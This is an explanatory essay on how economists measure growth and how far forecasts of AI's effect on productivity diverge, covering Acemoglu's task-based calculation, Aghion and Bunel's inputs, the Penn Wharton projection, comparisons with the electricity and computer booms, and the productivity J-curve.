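# Whether cheap machine intelligence could raise long-run economic growth, and what economists and executives forecast

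## How economists measure growth, and what would count as a change in it

Economic growth is the yearly increase in what an economy produces. In the United States, output per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since the 1870s, which doubles living standards every 35 years. Economists and technology executives disagree widely about whether artificial intelligence (AI), software that does work that until recently required a human mind, could change that pace. Some forecasters expect AI to add less than a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth over the next decade (an increase from 2 to 3 percent is one percentage point). Others think it could make the world economy double every two or three years. Much of this gap reflects real disagreement about machines, firms and research, but some of it arises because people forecast different quantities over different periods.

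### Output, hours and the remainder

The basic measure is gross domestic product (GDP), which the Bureau of Economic Analysis defines in its *Glossary* as the value of the final goods and services that a country produces. Only final goods are included, to avoid double counting, so the flour a bakery uses counts only as part of the price of the bread. Real GDP is GDP adjusted for inflation, and dividing it by the population gives real GDP per person. Predictions that AI will make a country twice as rich normally refer to real GDP per person.

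Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It can rise because each worker has more machines, buildings or software, which economists call capital deepening, or because the workforce is more skilled. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. New technology raises TFP, but so do economies of scale and the movement of workers from weak firms to strong ones.

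Growth accounting is the arithmetic that separates these parts. The 2025 figures for American private business outside farming, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), make a convenient example. Output grew 2.6 percent. Capital input grew 2.7 percent, and labour input, which combines hours with the skills of the workforce, grew 1.1 percent. Each input gets a weight equal to its share of costs, which on the published numbers works out at about 0.37 for capital and 0.63 for labour:

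0.37 × 2.7 + 0.63 × 1.1 ≈ 1.7

Inputs therefore account for 1.7 of the 2.6 points of output growth. The remaining 0.9 points are TFP growth, or 0.8 when the Bureau calculates it from unrounded figures. Growth in the same year can also be measured per hour worked. Hours rose 0.4 percent, so output per hour rose 2.2 percent. Capital deepening contributed 0.9 points of that increase, a more skilled workforce 0.4 and TFP 0.8. These contributions add up to 2.1 rather than 2.2 because of rounding.

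AI can add to more than one part of this sum. A new data centre is capital, while a law office that handles more cases with the staff and software it already has raises TFP. Some of the best-known forecasts are for TFP alone. Higher TFP makes further investment worthwhile, so in the textbook model, with capital's share at 0.37, a lasting one-point rise in TFP growth eventually raises growth in output per hour by about 1.6 points (1 divided by 0.63). Two economists with the same view of AI can therefore publish different numbers if one forecasts TFP and the other forecasts output per hour.

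GDP also misses some benefits. A free chatbot that saves a household an evening of paperwork adds almost nothing to it. Some people similarly argue that productivity growth only appears to have slowed since the early 2000s because the statistics undercount free services such as Google and Facebook. Jones (2023), a Stanford economist, doubts this explanation in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, because TFP growth fell furthest in manufacturing, the sector that statisticians are thought to measure best. It dropped there from 1.6 percent a year before 2003 to 0.4 percent after. Health is a larger omission. Timothy Taylor, managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, suggests on the blog Conversable Economist that better health and cleaner energy from AI-based research could matter more to people than any effect AI has on growth.

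### A richer economy or a faster one

Suppose that after ten years, AI has made a country 10 percent richer than it would otherwise have been. Without AI, the country would have grown 2 percent a year. With AI, it grows about 3 percent a year for those ten years, because ten yearly gains of just under 1 percent compound to 10 percent. If growth then returns to 2 percent, the country stays 10 percent ahead of where it would have been. Economists call this a level effect. With a growth effect, growth stays at about 3 percent, so the country is 10 percent ahead after ten years and 61 percent ahead after fifty.

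A temporary rise in growth and a lasting one produce identical statistics for the first decade. A run of 3 percent growth would therefore be good evidence that AI was having an effect, though a poor guide to whether the faster pace would last.

One way around the problem is to look at what kind of technology AI is. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, sort inventions into three types. The light bulb, an example of the first, raised productivity while workplaces were installing it, and then the boost to growth faded. The electric dynamo, an example of the second, did more because firms redesigned factories around electric motors and the technology kept improving. Economists call this second type, which spreads widely, keeps getting better and prompts further inventions, a general-purpose technology. The compound microscope, an example of the third, made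 research more efficient, which can raise growth for even longer. Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI, which produces text, code and images, has the traits of both the dynamo and the microscope. Their evidence is qualitative, however, and they don't estimate the size of the gain. They also warn that businesses have historically been slow to absorb technologies this important.

Compounding also converts a claim about future wealth into an annual growth rate. To be twice as rich in 15 years, a country must grow 4.7 percent a year, because 1.047 to the 15th power is about 2. To be ten times as rich in 15 years, it must grow 16.6 percent a year. Dividing 70 by the growth rate gives the approximate doubling time in years, which is 35 years at 2 percent and 7 years at 10 percent. This shortcut is less accurate at high rates; at 30 percent it gives 2.3 years, but the true figure is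 2.6. A country growing at its usual 2 percent will be 35 percent richer in 15 years, so someone who predicts that AI will bring a doubling in that time is crediting it with about 2.7 percentage points of growth a year.

### The 2 percent record

American income per person has grown at a nearly constant rate of about 2 percent a year since the 1870s, rising almost twentyfold over 150 years. It fell during the Great Depression, then returned to its earlier trend. Electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived during this period, and Jones points out that none of the great automating technologies sped up growth. Taylor sees this as a strong reason to expect AI to have a modest effect on total growth for a decade or two.

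People who think growth could explode cite the same record but place it within a longer one. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a study for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, goes back 10,000 years. Growth in world output first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900, so the first tenfold increase took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred. Steady growth is unusual in this longer record, and Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, call constant exponential growth "a recent historical anomaly".

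Estimates of output in 5000 BCE are clearly less reliable than modern national accounts, and Davidson gives the recent record more weight when predicting the near future. But the straight line in the recent record is partly peculiar to the United States, and the trend is less striking in England and the rest of Western Europe.

Jones suggests that perhaps a new general-purpose technology every few decades kept growth at 2 percent, and that growth would have slowed without them. This possibility makes the record harder to use as a test. Jones's accounting for the years since the 1950s gives it some support. Of the 2 percentage points, rising education contributed 0.5, a larger share of the population in work 0.2, and TFP 1.3. (TFP here includes the extra capital that higher productivity brings, so the figure is larger than the Bureau's.) About 0.7 of the 1.3 came from putting a growing share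 of the economy's effort into research. Education levels have nearly stopped rising, and the research share cannot rise forever. Jones estimates that the part of growth that could last may be only about 0.3 points.

AI's effect on growth should be measured against the growth that would have occurred without it, which nobody observes. If older sources of growth dwindled and AI kept the rate at 2 percent, AI could be adding more than a percentage point a year even though measured growth stayed the same.

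### Why ideas matter, and what they cost

Adding machines cannot sustain growth by itself in the standard models. With a fixed number of workers and no new technology, workers eventually have all the machines they can use, and one more adds very little. Ideas don't have this limit because any number of people can use the same one at once. Equipping a million workers with computers takes a million computers, as Jones puts it, but a single vaccine design can serve billions. Paul Romer built this point into growth theory in 1990 and later won a Nobel prize for it. The 2025 economics prize went to Joel Mokyr, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt "for having explained innovation-driven economic growth", according to Nobel Prize Outreach's *Economic sciences 2025* (2025).

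So far, ideas have come from people, so in Jones's version of the theory, living standards can keep growing in the long run only if the number of people looking for ideas keeps growing too. This is why growth economists are more interested in AI that does research than in AI that answers customer complaints.

The search for new ideas also seems to take more effort than it used to. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by what each one achieves, and measures both across industries, products and firms. In its best-known case, computer chips, the density of transistors doubled about every two years for decades, which is growth of 35 percent a year. Keeping that up now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues find rising effort and falling returns per researcher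 everywhere they look.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) disputes this interpretation. It finds that American firms get more patents per unit of research spending than they used to, and that the link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth has held fairly steady. The decline is instead in the part of firms' growth that patents do not account for. Patents are a doubtful measure of invention, since a firm can file more of them on smaller inventions, whereas chip density is a physical result. The disagreement matters for AI. If Bloom and colleagues are right, the number of automated researchers would have to rise quickly just to keep growth at its current rate. If Fort and colleagues are right, the slowdown has a cause other than a decline in invention, and more invention might not fix it.

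### Tasks, and how well one replaces another

Many of the models behind AI forecasts are task-based and treat output as the result of many tasks, each of which people or machines can do. A task passes from people to machines when machines can do it more cheaply. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) give the example of tilling soil, which people once did by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a tractor that steers by satellite.

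Within a task, then, machines can replace workers. But one task can't replace another in the same way, because however much a farmer tills, the seeds still have to be planted. Economists measure how easily more of one thing makes up for less of another with the elasticity of substitution. If something becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to its alternatives and people buy half a percent more of it relative to them, the elasticity is 0.5. Left and right shoes, an example from an earlier version of Trammell and Korinek's survey (2020), have an elasticity of zero, because a second left shoe is useless without a second right one, however little it costs. Factory-made and handmade goods replace each other easily, so their elasticity is above one.

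When the elasticity of substitution is below one, whatever becomes plentiful takes a shrinking share of spending, as food has done, and everything else remains essential. Tasks that nobody can yet speed up then limit total output. When the elasticity is above one, the plentiful good can replace the others, as factory goods did. Trammell and Korinek put the elasticity between labour and capital today at no more than one. Much of the disagreement among forecasters is about whether AI will raise it above one, and how soon.

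### The spread of forecasts

The forecasts fall roughly into three groups. Jones and Tonetti cite one estimate from each of the first two for how much AI will add to annual TFP growth over a decade. Daron Acemoglu estimates less than 0.1 percentage points, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices, estimate 0.7. The third group concerns explosive growth, which Davidson defines as at least 30 percent a year and considers plausible by 2100 but far from certain.

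The boundaries between the groups are conventions, and growth between 5 and 10 percent a year falls into none of them. The same forecast can also fall into different groups at different dates. In Jones and Tonetti's baseline simulation, output in 2040 is only 4 percent higher than it would have been without an acceleration, but growth eventually exceeds 5 percent a year. The third column below assumes that growth would be 2 percent a year without AI and that AI's effect lasts the full 15 years.

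| View | Effect of AI on yearly growth | Income per person after 15 years (today = 1) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | Adds less than about 0.5 points | 1.35 to 1.45 | Acemoglu: under 0.1 points of TFP |
| Middle | Adds about 0.5 to 3 points | 1.45 to 2.1 | Aghion and Bunel: 0.7 points of TFP |
| Transformative | Brings growth to 10 percent or more | 4.2 or more | Davidson: over 30 percent, plausible by 2100 |

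## The modest view: adding up the savings task by task

The best-known small forecast comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2024) calculates that AI will raise American total factor productivity (TFP) by no more than 0.66 percent in total over ten years, which is less than a tenth of a point a year. He gets this figure by multiplying four numbers. Two other economists put different numbers into the same formula and got a result ten times as large.

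In Acemoglu's task-based model, AI can raise output in four ways. It can take over tasks from people, or help people with tasks they still do, for instance by writing the routine parts of a programmer's code. It can also improve work that machines already do, such as IT security, or create new tasks and products. Acemoglu counts only the savings from taking over tasks and from helping people with them. He ignores work that machines already do because generative AI mostly affects other tasks. He also leaves out new products and faster science, and critics object most to those omissions.

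### Why small savings add up

Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, connects savings on single tasks to the output of a whole economy. If a task accounts for 1 percent of GDP and becomes 10 percent cheaper, TFP rises by 0.1 percent. Adding up all the tasks gives the total:

TFP gain = sum of (each task's share of GDP × the saving on that task)

In a competitive economy, adding up the direct savings on each task captures nearly all of the gain, even though firms buy more of a task when it gets cheaper, workers move to other jobs and prices change. An hour of work is worth about as much in one task as in another, because otherwise someone would already have moved it, so shifting a few hours around gains almost nothing. The saving counts the same whether it comes from replacing a worker or from helping one.

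The theorem assumes competitive markets and is exact only for small changes. The savings in Acemoglu's calculation are small enough that the inexactness matters little, but it matters more for critics who think AI makes some work ten times as fast.

### The four inputs

Acemoglu estimates the share of the economy that AI could affect using a study by Eloundou and colleagues. They had OpenAI's language model GPT-4 grade 19,265 tasks in O*NET, an American database of occupations, by how much of each task AI could do. The grades allow for software that developers had yet to build on top of the models. Acemoglu kept the tasks with a grade above 50 percent, grouped them into occupations and weighted each occupation by its total pay. The result was 20 percent of the wage bill, which he treats as 20 percent of GDP.

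Automating some of the tasks AI can do would cost more than it saved. Svanberg and colleagues studied computer vision, software that interprets images, and estimated that firms could profitably automate 23 percent of the exposed tasks. Acemoglu had no such estimate for language models, so he applied the 23 percent to all exposed tasks, which he admits is "not an innocuous step". By this estimate, the tasks that could be profitably automated account for 4.6 percent of GDP.

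Acemoglu takes the size of the saving from two experiments. Noy and Zhang gave office workers short writing tasks such as press releases, and those with ChatGPT finished 40 percent faster. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed a customer service company as it introduced an AI assistant, and staff with the assistant resolved problems about 14 percent faster. The two results average 27 percent. Acemoglu left out a third experiment, in which Peng and colleagues asked programmers to write a small web server. Those with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot finished 55.8 percent faster, but the task was unusually well defined and the tool had been trained on a great deal of similar code.

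These are savings on wages, and firms have other costs too. In the industries that do the exposed work, labour's share is 53.5 percent. The whole calculation is then:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066

When Acemoglu includes the programming experiment, the total rises from 0.66 to 0.89 percent. If the cost of computer vision falls by 10 percent a year, the profitable share rises to 30 percent and the total to about 0.9 percent. He still regards 0.66 percent as an upper bound, partly because the sum leaves out the cost of reorganising a business around AI. Greenwood and Yorukoglu, whom he cites, predicted that this stage would last at least 20 years for digital technologies.

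### Hard tasks, and the step from TFP to GDP

Acemoglu also thinks the experiments overstate AI's benefits because they tested tasks that are easy to learn. He calls a task easy if it has a reliable measure of success and a simple link between actions and results, as with boiling an egg. Diagnosing a persistent cough is hard because the right answer depends on the patient's history and there is no large, well-kept record of correct diagnoses to learn from. AI then has to imitate doctors, but without a measure of success it can't easily tell which ones to imitate, so it tends to perform about as well as the average doctor.

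To split the exposed tasks, Acemoglu's research assistant sorted their verbs by hand ("transcribe" and "draft" are easy, "diagnose", "advise" and "hire" are hard). He also sorted the broader work activities and 500 sample tasks, and a statistical model trained on these judgements classified all 4,089. About 73 percent, weighted by pay, came out easy. Nobody had measured savings on hard tasks, so Acemoglu assumed 7 percent of labour costs, half the figure from the customer service experiment. After adjusting for labour's share, the savings are 14.4 percent on easy tasks and 3.7 percent on hard ones:

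(0.033 × 0.144) + (0.013 × 0.037) ≈ 0.005

Before rounding, that is 0.53 percent over ten years. Acemoglu says the 7 percent is a guess, but it has little effect on the total. Treating hard tasks exactly like easy ones only brings the total back up to 0.66 percent.

GDP rises by more than TFP because higher productivity leads to more investment. Acemoglu puts capital's share of income at 0.43, so he divides the TFP gain by 0.57. TFP gains of 0.66 and 0.53 percent then become GDP gains of 1.16 and 0.93 percent. This assumes that capital grows only in proportion to output. If AI sets off the kind of investment that earlier automation did, the GDP gain is 1.4 to 1.56 percent. He adds that this further increase doesn't make people better off, because they consume less to fund the extra investment.

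Acemoglu doesn't expect AI to widen pay gaps as much as robots did, because it affects workers at different levels of education more evenly. He does expect owners of capital to gain relative to workers.

### Ten times as much from the same formula

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel reran the sum a few months after Acemoglu's first draft. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use 60, 50, 40 and 57 percent:

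0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 ≈ 0.068

That is 6.8 percent over ten years, or 0.68 points a year, which they regard as the middle of a range from 0.07 to 1.24 points. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator from the MIT Stone Center, which Acemoglu co-directs, shows the two sets of inputs side by side. It was last updated in November 2026 and also includes a third set, for the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, which range from 0.12 to 2.1 points a year. The last column below shows Acemoglu's 0.66 percent recalculated with only one input changed.

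| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Ten-year TFP gain if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Share of exposed tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.4% |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.7% |

No single change raises the gain above 2 percent. The tenfold gap comes from several moderate disagreements multiplied together, and the top two rows account for most of it.

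The 60 percent for exposure comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who looked at the abilities that occupations require rather than at their tasks. It is a share of tasks, and Aghion and Bunel have to assume that the share of GDP is similar. The two task-based estimates they cite are both close to 20 percent, which supports Acemoglu's figure. But Alexander Arnon found a problem with that figure while preparing a forecast for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. He explains in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) that Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five bands and scored a task 0.5 if AI could do 50 to 90 percent of it. Acemoglu read the score as "50 percent" and dropped the whole band. Arnon counts these tasks at 70 percent, the midpoint, and gives more weight to the band above, which brings exposure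 to 40 percent.

Arnon's reading follows the original definitions and better fits the experiments, since in both the writing and the customer service studies AI did part of the task and a person did the rest. On this evidence, 40 percent is a better number than 20 or 60, and that change alone doubles Acemoglu's total to 1.3 percent.

Both figures for the share worth automating come from Svanberg and colleagues. The 23 percent figure is based on constant computing costs. Aghion and Bunel let those costs fall by 22 percent a year, the rate in a study of chip prices by Besiroglu and Hobbhahn, which brings the share to about 50 percent after ten years. Acemoglu replies that a task doesn't get 22 percent cheaper when chips do, because firms also pay for programming and data. That is a fair point, but it supports a figure between the two rather than holding costs flat for a decade. Neither side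 has a good answer to the other weakness, which is that the study by Svanberg and colleagues is about computer vision. A firm usually sets up a vision system for one purpose, whereas one language model can help with most of the work in an office, so the profitable share could well be higher.

Aghion and Bunel point out that the customer service staff's gain grew with practice, from 14 percent in the first month to a steady 25 to 30 percent after about three. The later figure is clearly the right one for a ten-year forecast. Aghion and Bunel also put the programming experiment back in, which is more debatable and raises the average saving from about 33 percent to 40. One reason to prefer a lower estimate is that jobs contain many tasks. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* observes that a developer who writes code twice as fast still has to sit in meetings and wait for colleagues to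 review the code.

Aghion and Bunel say they are keeping Acemoglu's value for the labour share, so the difference between their figure of 0.57 and the 0.535 in his published version isn't really a disagreement.

### Penn Wharton's estimate

Arnon also uses Acemoglu's formula and adds a term for how quickly firms adopt AI. He starts with exposure of 40 percent and keeps Acemoglu's figure of 23 percent for the share of exposed tasks that are profitable to automate, so AI affects just under 10 percent of GDP. That rises to about 15 percent over two decades because the exposed industries are growing faster than the rest and more tasks become worth automating. Labour savings start at 25 percent, an average from studies of AI at work, and rise to 40 percent. The adoption curve is based on personal computers, the internet, smartphones and cloud computing. Ten years after each of these reached the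 mass market, 40 to 50 percent of workers were using it, and adoption then slowed.

AI's projected boost to TFP growth rises from 0.01 percentage points in 2025 to 0.09 in 2027 and about 0.2 at its peak in 2032, then fades as firms run out of profitable new uses. GDP is 1.5 percent higher by 2035 than it would have been without AI, nearly 3 percent higher by 2055 and 3.7 percent higher by 2075. AI has little lasting effect on the growth rate, which stays a little under 0.04 percentage points higher permanently because industries with faster productivity growth end up as a larger part of the economy.

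Arnon gives the same 1.5 percent for TFP and for GDP, so he seems to leave out the extra investment that Acemoglu adds in his last step. The right comparison is therefore with Acemoglu's 0.66 percent for TFP, not his 1.16 percent for GDP.

Arnon wrote that Penn Wharton would revise the projection as more data came in. In June 2026 the think tank Third Way was still citing the September 2025 version in its memo *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget*. The memo also reports that the Congressional Budget Office expects AI to add 0.1 points a year to TFP growth over the next decade, which is above Acemoglu's figure but still well within the modest view.

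### Old experiments and newer AI

An obvious objection is that the inputs describe early systems. The office workers in the writing experiment had ChatGPT-3.5, and the programmers had a tool based on GPT-3. Acemoglu has a partial answer, since the exposure grades allow for software that didn't exist yet. He also argues that only a larger share of tasks would change the result much.

Data on how people use AI give some reason to doubt that argument. Adhikari (2026), in *AI Economics*, compares Acemoglu's inputs with the Economic Index, in which the AI company Anthropic reports on the use of its models. In both, the tasks within AI's scope account for roughly 18 to 20 percent of wages. But the usage data show people working 9 to 12 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.2 to 1.6 times in laboratory experiments. Adhikari concludes that AI could add 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points a year to productivity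 growth.

But a ninefold speed-up can save at most 89 percent of the labour in a task. Putting 89 percent into Acemoglu's formula in place of 27 gives a ten-year gain of 2.2 percent. That is somewhat too low, because Hulten's theorem leaves out that people buy more of whatever gets so much cheaper. With an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, the value Acemoglu uses, a rough calculation gives 3.3 percent, still less than half of the bottom of Adhikari's range. So Acemoglu is mostly right about his own formula, since even very fast AI adds little to output if it affects only 4.6 percent of the economy. But the speed-up matters a great deal if AI also spreads further. With 40 percent of GDP exposed and half of that worth automating, the same calculation gives about 16 percent over ten years, or 1.5 percentage points a year.

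The ninefold figure is probably too high for work in general, because people use AI where it helps most, and the time they save on one step may go into checking the output or waiting for someone else. Even so, newer evidence has made the 27 percent figure outdated more clearly than any other input, although nobody has a solid replacement for it.

Some of Acemoglu's supporting assumptions also look dated. He argued that adoption would be slow because fewer than 1.5 percent of American businesses had invested in AI in 2019. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report that adoption is growing rapidly, though most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. The low figure for hard tasks looks doubtful too. "Hire" is on Acemoglu's list of hard verbs, yet a study by Jabarian and Henkel, included in Arnon's collection, found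 that when an AI voice agent interviewed job applicants, 17 percent more of them started work and 18 percent more stayed. These are improvements in quality rather than cost savings, so they don't fit neatly into the formula, but they suggest that AI can outperform the average person at a task of this kind.

### New products and faster science

Some critics think the formula covers too little, whatever its inputs, because it measures only savings on work that people already do. Much of what electricity and the internet contributed came from products and jobs that hadn't existed before, and Acemoglu agrees that new tasks could in principle matter more than all the savings he counts.

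He leaves them out for three reasons. They are hard to measure. AI companies are mostly trying to automate work and make money from personal data, so he doesn't expect many useful new tasks soon. And getting more of them may take new policies and institutions. He also warns that some new products would add to GDP while making people worse off. His example is an experiment in which students wanted $53 a month on average to give up TikTok or Instagram, but would have paid $19 to get themselves and everyone they knew off the platform. Applying that ratio to advertising, social media and computer security, he calculates that AI could add 2 percent to GDP while lowering welfare by the equivalent of 0.72 percent of consumption. This estimate is very speculative, as he says, because it treats all the advertising revenue of companies such as Google as though it came from addictive apps.

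His second reason matters most, and it is a prediction about what companies will choose to build. He has since worked hard to change companies' minds. In February 2026 he, David Autor and Simon Johnson published a paper on "pro-worker" AI, meaning tools that make human skills more valuable (summarised in Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker*, 2026). One of his examples is an electrician who gets reliable advice on an unfamiliar fault. If companies build such tools, his forecast is too low by his own account.

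Acemoglu gives research much less space. He mentions AI's successes in predicting the shapes of proteins and finding new crystals, then sets science aside because large advances of this sort "do not seem likely within the 10-year time frame". *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that one sentence on science isn't enough for a paper about AI's effect on the whole economy. It argues that even a moderate change, such as more fields making discoveries with large amounts of computing power, could double productivity growth. Acemoglu's time limit is easier to defend for materials and medicines than for software. Aghion and Bunel, who also leave research out of their 0.68-point estimate, note that someone still has to test millions of candidate materials in a laboratory. Even if Acemoglu's ten-year forecast of 0.66 percent is correct, growth could be much faster afterwards.

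### Acemoglu in 2026

Acemoglu has barely changed his numbers. In June 2026 he told *Fortune* that he expected AI to profitably automate about 5 percent of tasks over the next decade, raising TFP by about 0.55 percent and GDP by 1 to 1.5 percent (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*). In a July essay, which appeared in Chinese as 虎嗅网's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), he repeats that AI will fully replace less than 5 percent of work in ten years and argues that it is still far from reliable enough to take over whole jobs. He compares AI to speech recognition. The dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking was already 95 percent accurate in 1997, but corporate takeovers, poor marketing and incompatible software kept consumers from getting much out of the technology for the next two decades.

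Acemoglu's view of the technology has also changed little. The 2024 paper already called generative AI impressive and promising. In a Twitter exchange that the economist Joshua Gans collected in October, Acemoglu says there is "no doubt" that current models have impressive capabilities, and agrees that AI is "potentially very important and transformative". But he suspects that AI companies are creating "distorted intelligence rather than superintelligence", meaning brittle systems that malfunction more as people demand more of them. Gans (2026), in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, replies that a system can be both distorted and superintelligent, and objects to Acemoglu's proposal to confine AI to safe uses.

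Carollo and colleagues find only small effects on national productivity so far. This is equally consistent with Acemoglu's forecast and with a larger gain that has barely begun, since Penn Wharton projected only 0.01 points for 2025.

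## The middle view: AI as the next electricity or computer

Electricity and computers also did little for national productivity in their early years. Economists who hold the middle view expect AI to follow the same pattern, with a delay while firms reorganise and then a boom that adds roughly 0.5 to 3 percentage points a year to growth. They think that adding up AI's savings on existing tasks will inevitably underestimate the gain. In 1900, the same calculation for electricity would have included cheaper power for existing factories but missed most of the eventual gain, which came from factories that nobody had designed yet.

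*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) summarises an optimistic version of the case, made by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek in 2023. If AI makes people who do cognitive work 30 percent more productive, and such work is 60 percent of the economy, output rises by 18 percent (0.30 × 0.60), which they spread over ten years. They also add one percentage point to the growth rate permanently, because scientists and engineers would become more productive too. After 20 years, productivity nearly doubles, compared with a rise of a third without AI. But the 30 and 60 percent are round numbers chosen for illustration. The example shows what a gain of nearly three points a year would require, and the evidence that such gains happen comes mostly from history.

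### Estimating AI's effect from earlier booms

Aghion and Bunel, whose task-based calculation gives 0.68 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year, also made an estimate by historical analogy. They took labour productivity growth during an earlier technology boom and subtracted the growth rate in the years before it.

| Boom | Before | During | After | Increase (during minus before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
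| Electricity, Europe | 1.8% (1899–1913) | 3.1% (1921–1932) | 1.4% (1933–1938) | 1.3 points |
| Computers, United States | 1.4% (1984–1995) | 2.2% (1996–2007) | 1.0% (2008–2017) | 0.8 points |

If AI turns out like electricity or computers, it will add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth for about a decade. Growth then falls back once the whole economy has adopted AI, so the gain is a permanently higher level of output rather than permanently faster growth. The two methods give similar estimates when both are expressed as labour productivity. A TFP gain of 0.68 points becomes about one point of labour productivity growth after the extra investment it brings, which is within the historical range.

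The analogy only works if the technology caused the whole increase in growth. Aghion and Bunel leave out 1914 to 1920 to exclude the First World War and the recovery from it, but France and Belgium were still rebuilding well into the 1920s, so 1.3 points may overstate electricity's effect. The method also assumes that growth would otherwise have stayed at its earlier rate. Growth was lower after both booms than before them, and if the underlying trend was already falling, the booms were larger than the table suggests. Using the average of the before and after rates as the baseline gives 1.5 points for electricity and 1.0 for computers.

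A harder problem is that the two examples are famous because a boom followed them. Smartphones and social media also spread quickly and changed daily life, but Aghion and Bunel themselves point out that productivity growth in rich countries fell sharply as they did. The analogy can be used to estimate how much AI would add to growth if it is as useful to businesses as electricity was, but other evidence is needed to judge whether it is that useful.

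### Why electricity took so long

The economic historian Paul David gave the standard account of the delay in 1990. In 1899, electric motors provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share took roughly two more decades to reach half. Early factories had a central shaft, turned by water or steam, that drove every machine through belts. Machines had to stand along the shaft, with similar ones side by side. The first owners to electrify often replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shaft, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

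The large gains from electricity came when motors became small enough for each machine to have its own. Factory owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, which led to the assembly line. Many owners waited to make the change because keeping an old factory that still ran was cheaper than building a new one.

Today's equivalent of keeping the old shaft would be a company that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps every form, meeting and approval. But the history is a poor guide to when an AI boom would begin. Aghion and Bunel use a lag of 30 years and count from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s, so they expect gains within a few years. Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs, in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023), find that the electricity and computer booms both began about 20 years after the breakthrough, which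 would mean 2042 if counted from the release of ChatGPT. They also note that roughly half of American businesses had adopted the technology by the time each boom began. Adoption is a more useful marker because it doesn't depend on choosing a start date for AI.

### The computer boom of 1995 to 2005

The personal computer arrived in 1981, and six years later the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, estimates that output per hour in American business grew about 1.5 percent a year from 1974 to 1994, 2.8 percent from 1995 to 2004 and 1.3 percent over the next decade. After the ten years of faster growth, output per hour was about 14 percent higher than it would have been at the earlier rate.

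Syverson's figures imply an increase of 1.3 points during the computer boom, compared with Aghion and Bunel's 0.8. Aghion and Bunel use different data and extend the boom to 2007, which includes some slow years. So the gap between "as big as computers" and "as big as electricity" depends partly on the choice of statistics. Hatzius and colleagues put both the computer and electricity booms at around 1.5 points.

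One explanation Aghion and Bunel discuss for the end of the computer boom is that the boom helped create very large firms such as Google and Amazon, which added to growth at first but later discouraged new competitors. They warn that with AI, firms of that size control much of the data and computing power from the start. If they are right, an AI boom could be smaller or shorter than the computer boom.

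### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson have a theory, the productivity J-curve, of why productivity statistics look poor early on. A new general-purpose technology requires firms to retrain staff and redesign how they work. National accounts count software and research as investment, but most of this reorganisation as a running cost.

Take a firm with 100 workers that makes 100 units a year. It buys AI tools and moves ten workers out of production to redesign procedures, clean up data and train their colleagues. For the next two years it makes only 90 units a year. In the third year everyone is back in production, and the new methods raise output to 115 units.

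| Year | Workers in production | Units made | Reorganisation, valued at cost | Measured output per worker | Output per worker including reorganisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 100 | 115 | 0 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

Measured productivity falls 10 percent, stays flat, then jumps 28 percent, which traces a J on a chart. Both the fall and the jump are misleading, because the ten workers were building something of value during the fall, and true output later rose by 15 percent, part of which is the return on the 20 units of effort that went into reorganising. Across a whole economy, official figures understate productivity growth while this hidden investment is rising quickly and overstate it once the benefits arrive.

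Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson used share prices to measure the hidden part. Investors valued firms with a lot of computing equipment at far more than the equipment cost, and the economists attribute the difference to know-how and organisation. Including these assets, they calculate that American TFP in 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official level. The estimate depends on share prices, which could also reflect market power or excessive optimism.

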